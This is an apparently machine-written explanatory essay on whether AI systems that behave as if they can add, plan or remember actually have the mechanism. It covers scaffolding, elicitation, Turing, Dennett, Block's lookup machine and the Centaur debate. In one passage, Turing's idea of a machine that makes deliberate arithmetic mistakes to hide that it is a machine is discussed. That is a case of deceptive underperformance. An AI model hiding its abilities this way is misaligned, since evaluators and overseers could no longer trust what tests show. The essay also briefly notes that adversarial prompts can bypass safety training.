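# Does a system that behaves as if it has a cognitive capability have the mechanism for it? Partial implementation, simulation and scaffolding

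## What it means to show a capability, and three ways of falling short of having it

A cognitive capability is an ability such as adding, remembering, planning or reasoning. People usually credit an AI system with a capability because of what it produces. If it writes a workable plan, for example, they conclude that it can plan. But the system may have gone through only some of the steps that planning involves, put together something that resembles the plans in its training data, or received the plan from separate software. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about whether such a system has the capability, and about how to find out.

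### Four adders

Arithmetic is a convenient first example because everyone agrees on the right answers. Suppose four systems each print 95 when a user types 36 + 59.

The table adder holds a list of every pair of two-digit numbers with its sum, 8,100 entries. To add 36 and 59, it finds their entry and prints the sum. The calculator adder passes both numbers to a calculator and copies the result. The general adder works column by column, as schoolchildren do. It adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. It repeats this for as many columns as the numbers have. The three-digit adder follows the same routine but always stops after the third column.

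| System | 36 + 59 | 4,236 + 1,459 | 36 + 59, calculator disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table adder | 95 | no answer | 95 |
| Calculator adder | 95 | 5,695 | no answer |
| General adder | 95 | 5,695 | 95 |
| Three-digit adder | 95 | 695 | 95 |

A system's behaviour is what it prints for a given input. Its mechanism is the set of internal states and steps that cause that behaviour. For 36 + 59, all four systems behave identically, and the general adder and the three-digit adder also go through the same steps. Those two differ only in what they would do with longer numbers.

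The three-digit adder is a partial implementation, meaning that it has only some of the states and steps that the capability involves, or has them only for some inputs. The calculator adder depends on scaffolding, because something outside it does the adding. The table adder simulates addition in the loosest sense of the word, because it reproduces the results without the process. The general adder also simulates addition in one of the word's stricter senses, because it reproduces in electronics what a child does on paper, but few people would conclude that it isn't adding.

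Three questions were enough to tell these systems apart only because we already knew their designs. A lookup table with 81 million more entries would also pass the four-digit test (philosophers have taken this idea much further, to a table that holds a whole conversation). And a tester would think to disconnect a calculator only if they already suspected that the system had one.

### Language models and what surrounds them

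Most of the systems now in dispute have a language model at their core. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes such a model as a network of simple units whose connections each have a numerical weight. Training adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples until the network predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next in a text. Given "To be or not to", a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce longer text, software chooses a token, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Further training turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. "Model" here means the trained network alone, with its weights fixed.

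None of this settles which adder a language model resembles. Training rewards the network for putting 95 after "36 + 59 =", whether it memorised the answer or worked it out with a carrying routine. Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer from a model's being trained to predict tokens that this is all it does. The training objective shaped the model but doesn't fully describe what it learned to do. Enthusiasts can't rely on the objective either, since it doesn't guarantee that the model learned a general procedure.

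A model keeps information in two places, its weights and its context. The weights store what it learned in training, and only more training changes them. The context is the text and other input available to the model when it produces its next output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares the context to working memory. In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps, such as "6 + 9 is 15, carry 1", into its context and then reads them back as input.

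The scaffold is the software around the model. Van Duijn and colleagues call it a harness and define an agent as a language model plus a harness. The scaffold builds the prompts, processes the answers, keeps track of the state of the task and calls tools, looping until the task is complete. If a model needs a calculator, it writes a request, and the scaffold runs the calculator and puts the result into the context. A scaffold can also save notes and bring them back later. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such techniques, external memory turns a problem of recall into one of recognition and retrieval, so the model faces a different task than it would alone.

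This raises the question of the bearer of a capability, the thing credited with having it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) define a language model narrowly, as the core function from a list of tokens to a score for each possible next token. They treat everything else, including the procedure that picks a token from the scores, as part of the background conditions of a test. They regard this choice as largely a convention, and they allow that a complex scaffold may amount to a new model.

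Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer to test the whole system. Their framework, written at Google DeepMind, compares AI systems with people across ten cognitive faculties. They argue that isolating the model is becoming impractical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the parts may not separate cleanly. Scores for the model alone, in their view, would also give little information about the product people use. They concede that this approach is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) treats the same arrangements as "capability contortions". It argues that very long contexts make up for a missing long-term memory and external search makes up for imprecise recall, which together create an illusion of generality. Models score near zero on its measure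 of storing new long-term memories.

Much of this disagreement comes from people's different purposes, though these don't determine whether the calculator adder can add. A buyer wants to know what the whole product will do, while someone asking how close machines are to human learning has reason to discount the notebook.

The same difficulty arises in an informal typology of machine cognition posted on an online forum in December 2025. It sorts cognitive capabilities into seven "rings": reactive, perceptual and associative, model-based, contextual and abstract, metacognitive (monitoring one's own reasoning), social, and persistent. A thermostat has the first two. According to the typology, a system may implement a ring partially, approximate it through simulation, or show the associated behaviour without the mechanisms. By the author's own account, this is an amateur's first draft, written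 without expertise in cognitive science and with heavy help from language models, so it has no authority as a classification. It is valuable because its author admits to being unsure what it means when a capability is "externally scaffolded or simulated rather than internally maintained". For example, the typology rates a bare language model as weak on persistence and says that an agent with memory and tools may reach the persistent ring, yet both could contain the same network with the same weights.

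### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition presupposes a human mind. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having competence because of panic.

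Harding and Sharadin give a machine version of the lucky success. A user tells a chatbot to reply 57 to whatever comes next, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct but is no evidence that the model can add.

A system can also fail a test of a capability it has. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models track subject-verb agreement. In one condition, Hu and Frank showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was the better sentence, 1 or 2. In the other, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often produced better results. Answering a question about grammar is an extra demand, and a model that fails at it may still be sensitive to the grammar. Similarly, a small network trained on a form of addition can contain a general procedure and still give wrong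 answers because memorised sums interfere with it.

For this reason evaluators put effort into elicitation, which means prompting, training or equipping a model so that it shows the most it can do. It is hard to tell when elicitation stops revealing an ability and starts supplying one. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who fails a problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. The paper holds the digits, but she still does the carrying, which a calculator would do for her. Many cases fall between these two and are harder to judge, such as a prompt that spells out the method step by step.

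The three-digit adder could fail on 4,236 + 1,459 for two different reasons. Its routine may be fully general but lack room to store a fourth column, in which case the failure looks like a limit on performance, much like a person losing track of a long sum. Or its designer may have written separate instructions for units, tens and hundreds and then stopped, in which case the system lacks part of the competence itself. It prints 695 either way. Giving it more storage would distinguish the two cases, since only the general routine would then go on to add the thousands.

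### What a capability is, and how anyone would know

Harding and Sharadin ask what people mean when they say that a model can do something, and what sort of evidence bears on that claim. The first question is constitutive, since it concerns what having the capability consists in, and the second is evidential.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a machine-learning paper on transferring capabilities between models, answers the constitutive question with a formula. A capability is a measurable behaviour with a score m. A model M has it if the average score over a range of questions q and prompts p clears a baseline τ,

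E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ,

by a significant margin, and if small rewordings do not upset the result. The paper calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. Nothing in the definition concerns how the model gets its answers. Apply it to two-digit sums and all four adders qualify, provided that the calculator counts as part of M. With sums of up to ten digits, drawn evenly across the lengths, the table adder and the three-digit adder drop out. So even on a purely behavioural definition, "can it add?" has no answer until someone states the range.

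Psychologists know the evidential question as construct validity, the question of whether a test measures the ability it was designed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) raises it for benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. Connecting a score on a "reasoning" benchmark with reasoning requires a further argument.

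Van Duijn and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which the general adder can illustrate. Behavioural evidence is the list of sums it gets right. Representational evidence would be an internal state from which an observer can read off the carried 1. Mechanistic evidence would come from an intervention, such as changing that state to 0 and finding that the system prints 85. This kind of evidence is the most informative, because a system can carry information that it never uses, but it is also the scarcest. In their survey of research on understanding, world models, theory of mind, self-knowledge and consciousness, behavioural studies predominate in every area, and for models running inside a scaffold the other two kinds of evidence are mostly missing.

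What a capability is and how to test for it are separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other. Someone who thinks that adding consists in following the right procedure may still have to rely on test scores, because the company that owns the model keeps its weights private. Looking inside the model is also useful to someone who thinks that only behaviour matters, because finding that a routine stops after three columns helps predict errors on sums that nobody has tried. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes and deliberately leave open how it does so, which is a decision about measurement rather than a theory of what capabilities are.

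There are five main views on the constitutive question. On the first, a system has a capability if it succeeds reliably over the stated range, whatever goes on inside. On the second, the success must also come from the right kind of mechanism, which rules out the table adder however long its table. On the third, for some capabilities, simulating the process well enough is carrying it out, and calculation is the easiest example. Defenders of extended cognition hold a fourth view, that tools and notes outside the model can be parts of the system that has the capability, so the adder and its calculator together can add. The fifth replaces the single verdict with a record of which components of the capability are present, for which inputs, and what supplies them.

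Some of these views are compatible. A person can insist on the right mechanism and still accept that half of it sits in a calculator. But the view that reliable behaviour is enough directly conflicts with the demand for a mechanism, as in the case of the table adder.

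## The view that reliable behaviour is enough

On this view, having a capability means being disposed to succeed, so a system can add if it would give the right sum whenever someone asked for one. People mostly judge one another's abilities this way. Someone hiring a translator reads a few of the candidate's translations, perhaps asks for another on the spot, and doesn't wonder how the candidate's brain produces them.

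### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. He thought that settling the meaning of "machine" and "think" from common usage would amount to taking an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when the man played.

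Turing treated success at the imitation game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose. He also expected the questioning to be searching. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of a sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. Turing compared this to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". His well-known forecast set a lower standard. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning, which would leave a great deal untested.

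Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, interprets Turing's proposal as saying that only behaviour counts as evidence, so two systems with the same outputs are equally intelligent. Turing had argued that nobody observes other people's thinking either, and that people rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks". Konigsberg answers that we have evidence beyond conversation that other people think, because they share our nervous system, our kind of childhood and our evolutionary history. That is a good point about evidence, but it doesn't refute the view that a capability is a disposition to succeed. Someone who holds that view can use facts about the nervous system as evidence of how a person would behave in untested situations.

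### Dennett's intentional stance

Turing called the question of whether machines can think too meaningless to deserve discussion. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that a similar question, whether a system really has beliefs, has an objective answer that depends on the system's behaviour.

Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. An observer taking the design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. An observer taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player uses the intentional stance when she expects the computer to leave a knight alone because the computer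 would lose a rook by taking it. For Dennett, a true believer is any system for which the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of behaviour.

Dennett denied that his view would give beliefs to a lectern. A lectern stays where it is, as it would if it believed itself to be at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there, but he replied that this story adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew that it would stay put. He also denied that beliefs exist only for observers who need the shortcut. An observer is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is a matter of fact. According to Dennett, Martians who could predict every particle in a stockbroker's body as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors would still miss that countless other finger movements and vocal vibrations would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market.

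Dennett also thought that being a believer places limits on a system's internal organisation. The control unit of a simple thermostat could also regulate the water in a tank. If engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, its internal organisation would have to become far more complex and would suit hardly any other task. But he regarded whether each belief corresponds to a separate brain state as a further empirical question, and thought the beliefs could be real even if they did not. Applied to capabilities, his view implies that a capability is a pattern of success, which the mechanism explains.

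Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that it may become reasonable, on practical grounds, to attribute understanding to language models. People already do this with one another because it lets them predict behaviour while ignoring the complicated mechanics behind it. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, calls the stance the best available tool for explaining what these models do. Dennett asked for more than a useful predictive tool, though, and a model's behaviour often doesn't follow a consistent pattern. He accepted that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Similarly, if a model adds correctly under one phrasing and wrongly under another, there may be no fact about whether it can add, unless someone can say which failures count as evidence that it can't.

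### What it is for a model to try

One of Turing's sample questions is to add 34957 to 70764. After about 30 seconds the witness answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he notes that a machine playing the game would put deliberate mistakes into its arithmetic to avoid being identified as a machine. Such a machine can add, although someone who only counted its right answers might conclude that it can't.

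Philosophers have long said that a person can do something if they would succeed on trying. Harding and Sharadin adapt this idea to machines. They start from what they take to be the working assumption in machine learning, that a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and a particular way of choosing tokens. On this assumption, failure under one prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, because it may succeed under another. But coincidental successes would also count as evidence of ability, so Harding and Sharadin count a success or failure only when the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task.

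The paper replaces the idea of trying with that of being directed at the task, and it doesn't claim that the model has a will or intentions. In its behavioural test for being directed at the task, the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. The table shows the expected results for the question "What is 23 + 34?" when the model has answered 57.

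| Instruction before the question | 23 changed to 24 | "+" changed to "plus" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Always reply 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Reply with a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably a different number | Probably a different number | No |

A model's answers can also track the correct sum and still be wrong. If the model answered 56 to the original question and 57 after the change to 24, its answers would rise with the sum but be off by one each time.

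To apply the analysis, an evaluator poses many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't directed at the task, and checks the rest. The system must succeed reliably across the questions, but it only needs to do so under one set of conditions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour across groups of similar test items. On that definition, one failed item doesn't show that the system lacks the capability, since ambiguous wording or an error in reading off the answer could have caused the failure. How much reliability is enough depends on the capability. Harding and Sharadin point out that even one success at producing hate speech may be a concern.

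The analysis also distinguishes worked examples in the prompt, which make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, from a chain of thought, which makes the same attempt more likely to succeed. On this account, safety training mostly reduces how often a model tries to produce harmful text, which is why an adversarial prompt can still elicit the ability.

The view that reliable behaviour is enough has difficulty with models that never try. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it can no longer produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin concede the problem and suggest amending the view to require that some action practically available to the model would lead it to succeed. They also caution against relying on too few attempts. If a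 model tries only 12 questions out of 1,000 and gets all 12 right, its perfect record is weak evidence of the capability.

The table adder passes because its answers change with the numbers and, if it can read the rewording, stay correct when the question is reworded. Harding and Sharadin accept this kind of result. They imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries because he has memorised the label of each one. If he has memorised every Ming vase, they think it seems fair to say that he can detect forgeries. If he has memorised only some, he lacks the general ability, though he could do the job at an auction house that never showed him any others. The same verdict is much harder to defend for Ned Block's imagined machine, which holds conversations from a stored table.

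They also admit that their two-part test can't distinguish capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model. If the best explanation depends on the model's internal computation, then whether the model has the capability depends on it too, and reliable behaviour is not enough. A strict defender of the view has to rely on the two-part test alone and deny that there is any difference between adding and doing something that gives the same outputs as addition on every possible input.

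### Why risk assessors test behaviour, tools included

People who assess dangerous capabilities have practical reasons to be strict in this way. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack does the same damage whether the system found the weak point by reasoning or recalled it from training data.

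The same reasoning extends to the tools attached to a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that models less advanced than the leading ones may still pose systemic risks, for example through scaffolding. A developer also doesn't control what others will attach. In *Measuring the Impact of Post-Training Enhancements* (2024), METR, which evaluates the autonomous capabilities of AI systems, recommends adding a safety margin to test results because later improvements could come from the developer or from malicious outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights.

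In this field, "capability" means roughly the most that a system could do when used skilfully, and a test score only estimates it. METR's elicitation guidelines are meant to approximate an agent's "full potential capability". In its framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. (OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.) The estimate can also become outdated while the model stays the same. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that better scaffolds or further training could make openly released models much more dangerous over time, and that a developer can hardly run a test that represents the efforts of the entire research community.

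All this justifies testing the equipped system by its results, but it gives less support to the claim that the model alone has the capability. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create any itself, and a risk assessor needs to know what those programmers can do with the model.

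### How much help is too much?

If the right help can reveal a capability, a defender of the behavioural view has to say when help supplies one instead. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing replied that the engine may "in a sense" have had the power to think for itself, because with enough storage and speed and a suitable program it could have mimicked any digital machine that had that power. But if programming counts as elicitation, every general-purpose computer already has every capability that any computer will ever have, and the word "capability" is useless to an evaluator.

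Scaffolds raise the same problem. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that picks every token at random. Suppose that it chooses from 100,000 tokens, one of which is the right sum, and that a scaffold lets it guess up to a million times, stopping when a checker approves an answer. The chance of at least one correct guess is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent. The system adds reliably, and its answers change with the numbers being added, as the two-part test requires, but the checker is doing the arithmetic. If the scaffold is only a background condition, the analysis implies that the random model can add. Harding and Sharadin do say that an especially complex scaffold creates a new model, but this checker could be as simple as a pocket calculator.

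The boundary is no clearer when training is involved. *The Master Key Hypothesis*, which divides capabilities into latent and absent, draws it at training itself. Harding and Sharadin also treat a further-trained model as a new one, but they add that if very little training was enough to produce an ability, that is indirect evidence that the old model had it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed computing budget. A problem counts as impossible for the model if this probability is below a tiny threshold ε, and as reliably solved if it is above a higher threshold δ. The problems in between are the frontier of the model's learning. One could then say that training sharpens an ability when it makes a frontier problem reliably solvable, and creates one when the problem starts out as impossible.

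If reliable behaviour is the test for a capability, the result depends on the number of steps in the task. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it solves the whole problem 0.6 per cent of the time. Training that raises each step to 95 per cent lifts the total to about 60 per cent. Measuring only the final answers would make the ability seem to appear almost from nothing, even though the model improved modestly at each of the ten steps.

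The best reply in defence of the behavioural view is to include the help a model receives in the claim about its ability. An evaluator then asks whether the model can add given a certain prompt, number of attempts and amount of further training, and settles these before choosing the questions. A 300-word prompt is too short to list 8,100 sums, so a model that gets them all right with that prompt must be contributing something. To find out what, the evaluator can run further behavioural tests, changing one part at a time. The guessing scaffold still succeeds with a random model inside it, so its success is not evidence of ability in whatever model it contains. A random model would rarely write a valid request to a calculator, so a model that uses the calculator properly has at least that skill. Disconnecting the calculator shows whether the model can also add.

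But the same 300 words could set out the whole routine for adding in columns. Suppose a model can add with those instructions and fails without them. A defender of the view will say that no other fact settles whether the ability is really the model's own. This position is consistent, but it makes "the model can add" shorthand for a claim about the model with a particular amount of help, and how much help to allow depends on the purpose. Someone assessing dangerous capabilities should allow a lot, because an attacker will use whatever works, while someone who wants to know what a model learned in training should allow very little.

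## The view that the right kind of mechanism is required

Many people hesitate to say that the table adder adds, because it only looks up answers. Some philosophers think this hesitation is justified, because whether a system has a capability depends partly on the steps that produce its answers. They disagree about which steps qualify. Some exclude only looking up stored answers, while others require the system to follow the same steps that people do.

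### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981) called this view psychologism and gave the best-known argument for it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He held that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence, because they process information differently. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all.

Block began by strengthening the opposing view. If intelligence is a disposition to talk sense, then a paralysed person and someone pretending to be stupid both lack it. Block therefore let his opponents define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, a capacity that both people keep. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensibly" without presupposing intelligence.

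He then described a machine that meets the definition. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in an hour. In his example, a huge team of programmers lists every such string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. They keep the replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When an interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the next remark, it finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. Another version stores a tree with one reply to each possible remark, followed by a branch for each remark the interrogator might type next.

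Block thought that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". When it makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of for that very conversation. He denied that this reasoning counts against every programmed machine. If programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, it can produce replies that they never thought of, and the intelligence in those replies is the machine's own.

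Block's argument doesn't depend on the programmers. He added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by cosmic accident. In his view, it lacks "richness" of information processing. He admitted he couldn't say much about what richness is, but thought he didn't need to, just as someone without a better definition of life could still reject one that implied paper clips were alive.

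*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One obvious weakness in its behaviour is that it can't discuss this morning's news, because its tapes are older. Block's answer to this complaint was that a castaway who had heard no news for 25 years could still be intelligent.

### How big the machine would have to be

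Block estimated that an hour's conversation would require about 10^1500 strings. Even if the interrogator could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn and the conversation lasted 30 turns, the tree would have 1,000^30, or 10^90, branches. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store ten billion branches.

Block replied that his machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could build it. Dennett suggested repairing the claim by requiring the system to reply sensibly without a combinatorial explosion, in which the resources it needs multiply with every extra turn. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also found the condition ambiguous, since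 it could require a system either to avoid the explosion altogether or only to postpone it for long enough. Human thinking may only postpone it, so people might not meet the stricter requirement, and some version of his machine might meet the weaker one.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, agreed that Block was right in principle but used points about sampling and storage to argue that a conversation can reveal whether a system meets Dennett's condition.

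Suppose a judge tries k randomly chosen conversations and the system handles at least three-quarters of them. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of it doing this well would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. The judge can therefore be confident that the system could also have handled a large share of the conversations nobody tried. If the system works from a list, it must have stored replies for that whole share.

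The universe doesn't have enough room to store all the possible conversations. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each additional character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. Shieber put the universe's storage capacity at no more than 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous figure. The number of possible conversations exceeds this after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

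In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber refined the calculation. A memorising machine that used the whole universe for storage could keep up a conversation for 36.6 seconds, and a universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals would take billions of years to cross such a machine, and allowing for their travel time lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

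Any physical system that can hold a long conversation on any subject must therefore compress, generating its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. In practice, a chatbot that talks sensibly for an hour is not just a stored list. Shieber acknowledged that Block's conceptual point still stands. He claimed only to have answered Block's argument, and left open whether some other argument shows that an unintelligent system could pass the Turing test.

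Smaller lists are still a practical problem, because a cheap memory chip can hold the table adder's whole list, and a model can memorise the answers to a benchmark of a few thousand published questions. Shieber's sampling argument only works if the system's designers can't predict the judge's questions. He compared a test that breaks this rule to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to subjects the system can handle, though the transcript looks just as impressive to everyone else.

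Compression also does not guarantee a general method. The three-digit adder is highly compressed, since a few lines of instructions let it add a million pairs of numbers, but it fails on longer numbers.

### Centaur and the ascription fallacy

The argument about mechanism has resumed over a real system, Centaur. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than ten million choices by human participants. Centaur predicts what a participant will choose next, and its makers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition.

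Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse them of the "ascription fallacy", which is inferring from a system's human-level performance that it works as people do, and then using theories about people to explain its outputs. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so we should expect a good match whatever mechanism it learned, and many different mechanisms could produce the same choices.

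To support this, Da Pelo and colleagues tried to match Centaur's results on the two-step task without its special training. In each round of this game, the player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30 per cent of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly over the game. After finding treasure, a player who repeats successful choices will take the same rocket again, but one who considers where each rocket usually goes will switch if the flight was an unusual one, because the other rocket is more likely to return to that planet. People use a mixture of these strategies, and Centaur reproduces how the mixture varies from person to person.

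The researchers gave five general-purpose models a description of the game, along with software that retrieved information about each round and added it to the model's context. They took 300 human choices from 150 rounds and asked each model to make each choice 150 times. They used the share of answers that matched the human's choice as the model's probability p for that choice. The score is the average of −log p, so lower is better, and a coin toss scores 0.693.

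| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 each |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieval | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek R1 with retrieval | 0.58 |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 without Centaur's training | 0.63 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, outcomes withheld | 0.669 |
| GPT-5.1, outcomes withheld | 0.688 |

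The gap between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.095), while the other four models did significantly worse than Centaur. All five beat the psychologists' model.

The last two rows greatly weaken the comparison. The retrieved information included which aliens would hand over treasure in that round, which the human players could only guess. Without that information, the two models that the researchers retested did little better than a coin toss. The experiment still shows that a system can score almost as well as Centaur by a process quite unlike human learning, in this case reading the outcomes in advance, and this is enough to support the argument against inferring mechanism from fit. It doesn't show that a general model can match Centaur without that information.

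The scores also come from different methods. Centaur's probabilities came directly from the network, while Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate theirs from repeated answers. They used a setting meant to make a model answer the same way every time, so the variation they counted may not reflect the probabilities inside the model. They therefore describe the comparison as approximate.

They treat evidence from brain scans in a similar way. Centaur's makers had reported that training brought its internal states closer to human brain activity. Da Pelo and colleagues asked general models to predict activity in 14 brain regions during the game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human data. But the instructions included a sample set of values, and a model could do well by copying a pattern that hardly changes from one decision to the next. They admit this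 and conclude that a high correlation of this kind is weak evidence of a brain-like mechanism. Their figure can't be compared with the peak of 0.37 reported for Centaur, because that came from using the model's internal states to predict activity.

### The Minimal Cognitive Grid

If behaviour can't identify the mechanism, anyone who requires the right mechanism needs another way to check for it. Da Pelo and colleagues use the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which Antonio Lieto introduced in 2021. Systems are scored on how far their mechanisms match a theory of human cognition, how many kinds of task they cover, and how closely their accuracy, errors and timing match people's. Mechanism counts for half of the total score, and the other two count for a quarter each.

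To rate the mechanism, evaluators draw up a list of constraints from the theory. Each constraint i has a weight w_i, and the weights add up to 1. The score s_i is 1 if the system implements the mechanism in question and 0 if it doesn't. The structural score S, the functional score F and the functional/structural ratio R are then

S = Σ w_i s_i, F = 1 − S, R = F / (S + 0.01).

The 0.01 prevents division by zero when a system meets no constraints. A ratio above 1 means that the system mostly reproduces the results without the mechanisms. A further formula converts the ratio into an index between 0 and 1:

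index = (1/R) / (1 + 1/R).

Suppose that a theory supplies four constraints of equal weight and a system meets one of them. Then S = 0.25, R = 0.75/0.26 = 2.88, and the index is 0.257. That is very close to S, and not by coincidence. Multiplying the top and bottom of the last formula by R gives 1/(1 + R), and substituting for R gives

index = (S + 0.01) / 1.01.

For all the ratios, then, the index is almost exactly the weighted share of constraints that the system meets.

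For the two-step task, the constraints are learning step by step from feedback, using the routes to work out the value of each rocket, keeping information in memory between the first choice and the outcome, and having a memory as limited as a person's. The first two are weighted one-third each and the two about memory one-sixth each. Centaur meets only the constraint of keeping information in memory, which gives it an index of 0.17. It scores 0.96 for matching human performance, 0.37 for generality and 0.42 overall. When the researchers varied the weights by up to 30 per cent, the overall score stayed between 0.32 and 0.51.

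These figures look more precise than the judgments behind them. Each constraint scores 0 or 1, so a system that implements half of a mechanism must be scored as having all of it or none. Researchers can give partial credit only by dividing the constraint, as they did with memory. If they had kept memory as a single constraint with a weight of one-third, Centaur's index would have been 0.01 or 0.34, depending on whether they scored memory 0 or 1. Oddly, the grid does allow a score of 0.5 for partly covering a type of task.

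The zeros are also open to question. Centaur gets no credit for learning from feedback because its weights don't change during the game. But its context includes the earlier rounds, so earlier rewards can still affect later choices. It gets no credit for using the routes because it produces each choice in a single pass through the network, with no explicit representation of where the rockets tend to go. The researchers inferred this from the type of network without examining Centaur's internal states, but a network can learn representations that nobody designed into it.

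### Is it a bias to ask for the human mechanism?

Centaur loses a sixth of the available credit because it doesn't forget as people do. That's fair if the question is whether Centaur explains human choices, since a good theory of human memory should include its limits. But it would be a strange reason to deny that Centaur can remember. Da Pelo and colleagues themselves compare such systems to aeroplanes, which can fly even though they explain little about how birds do.

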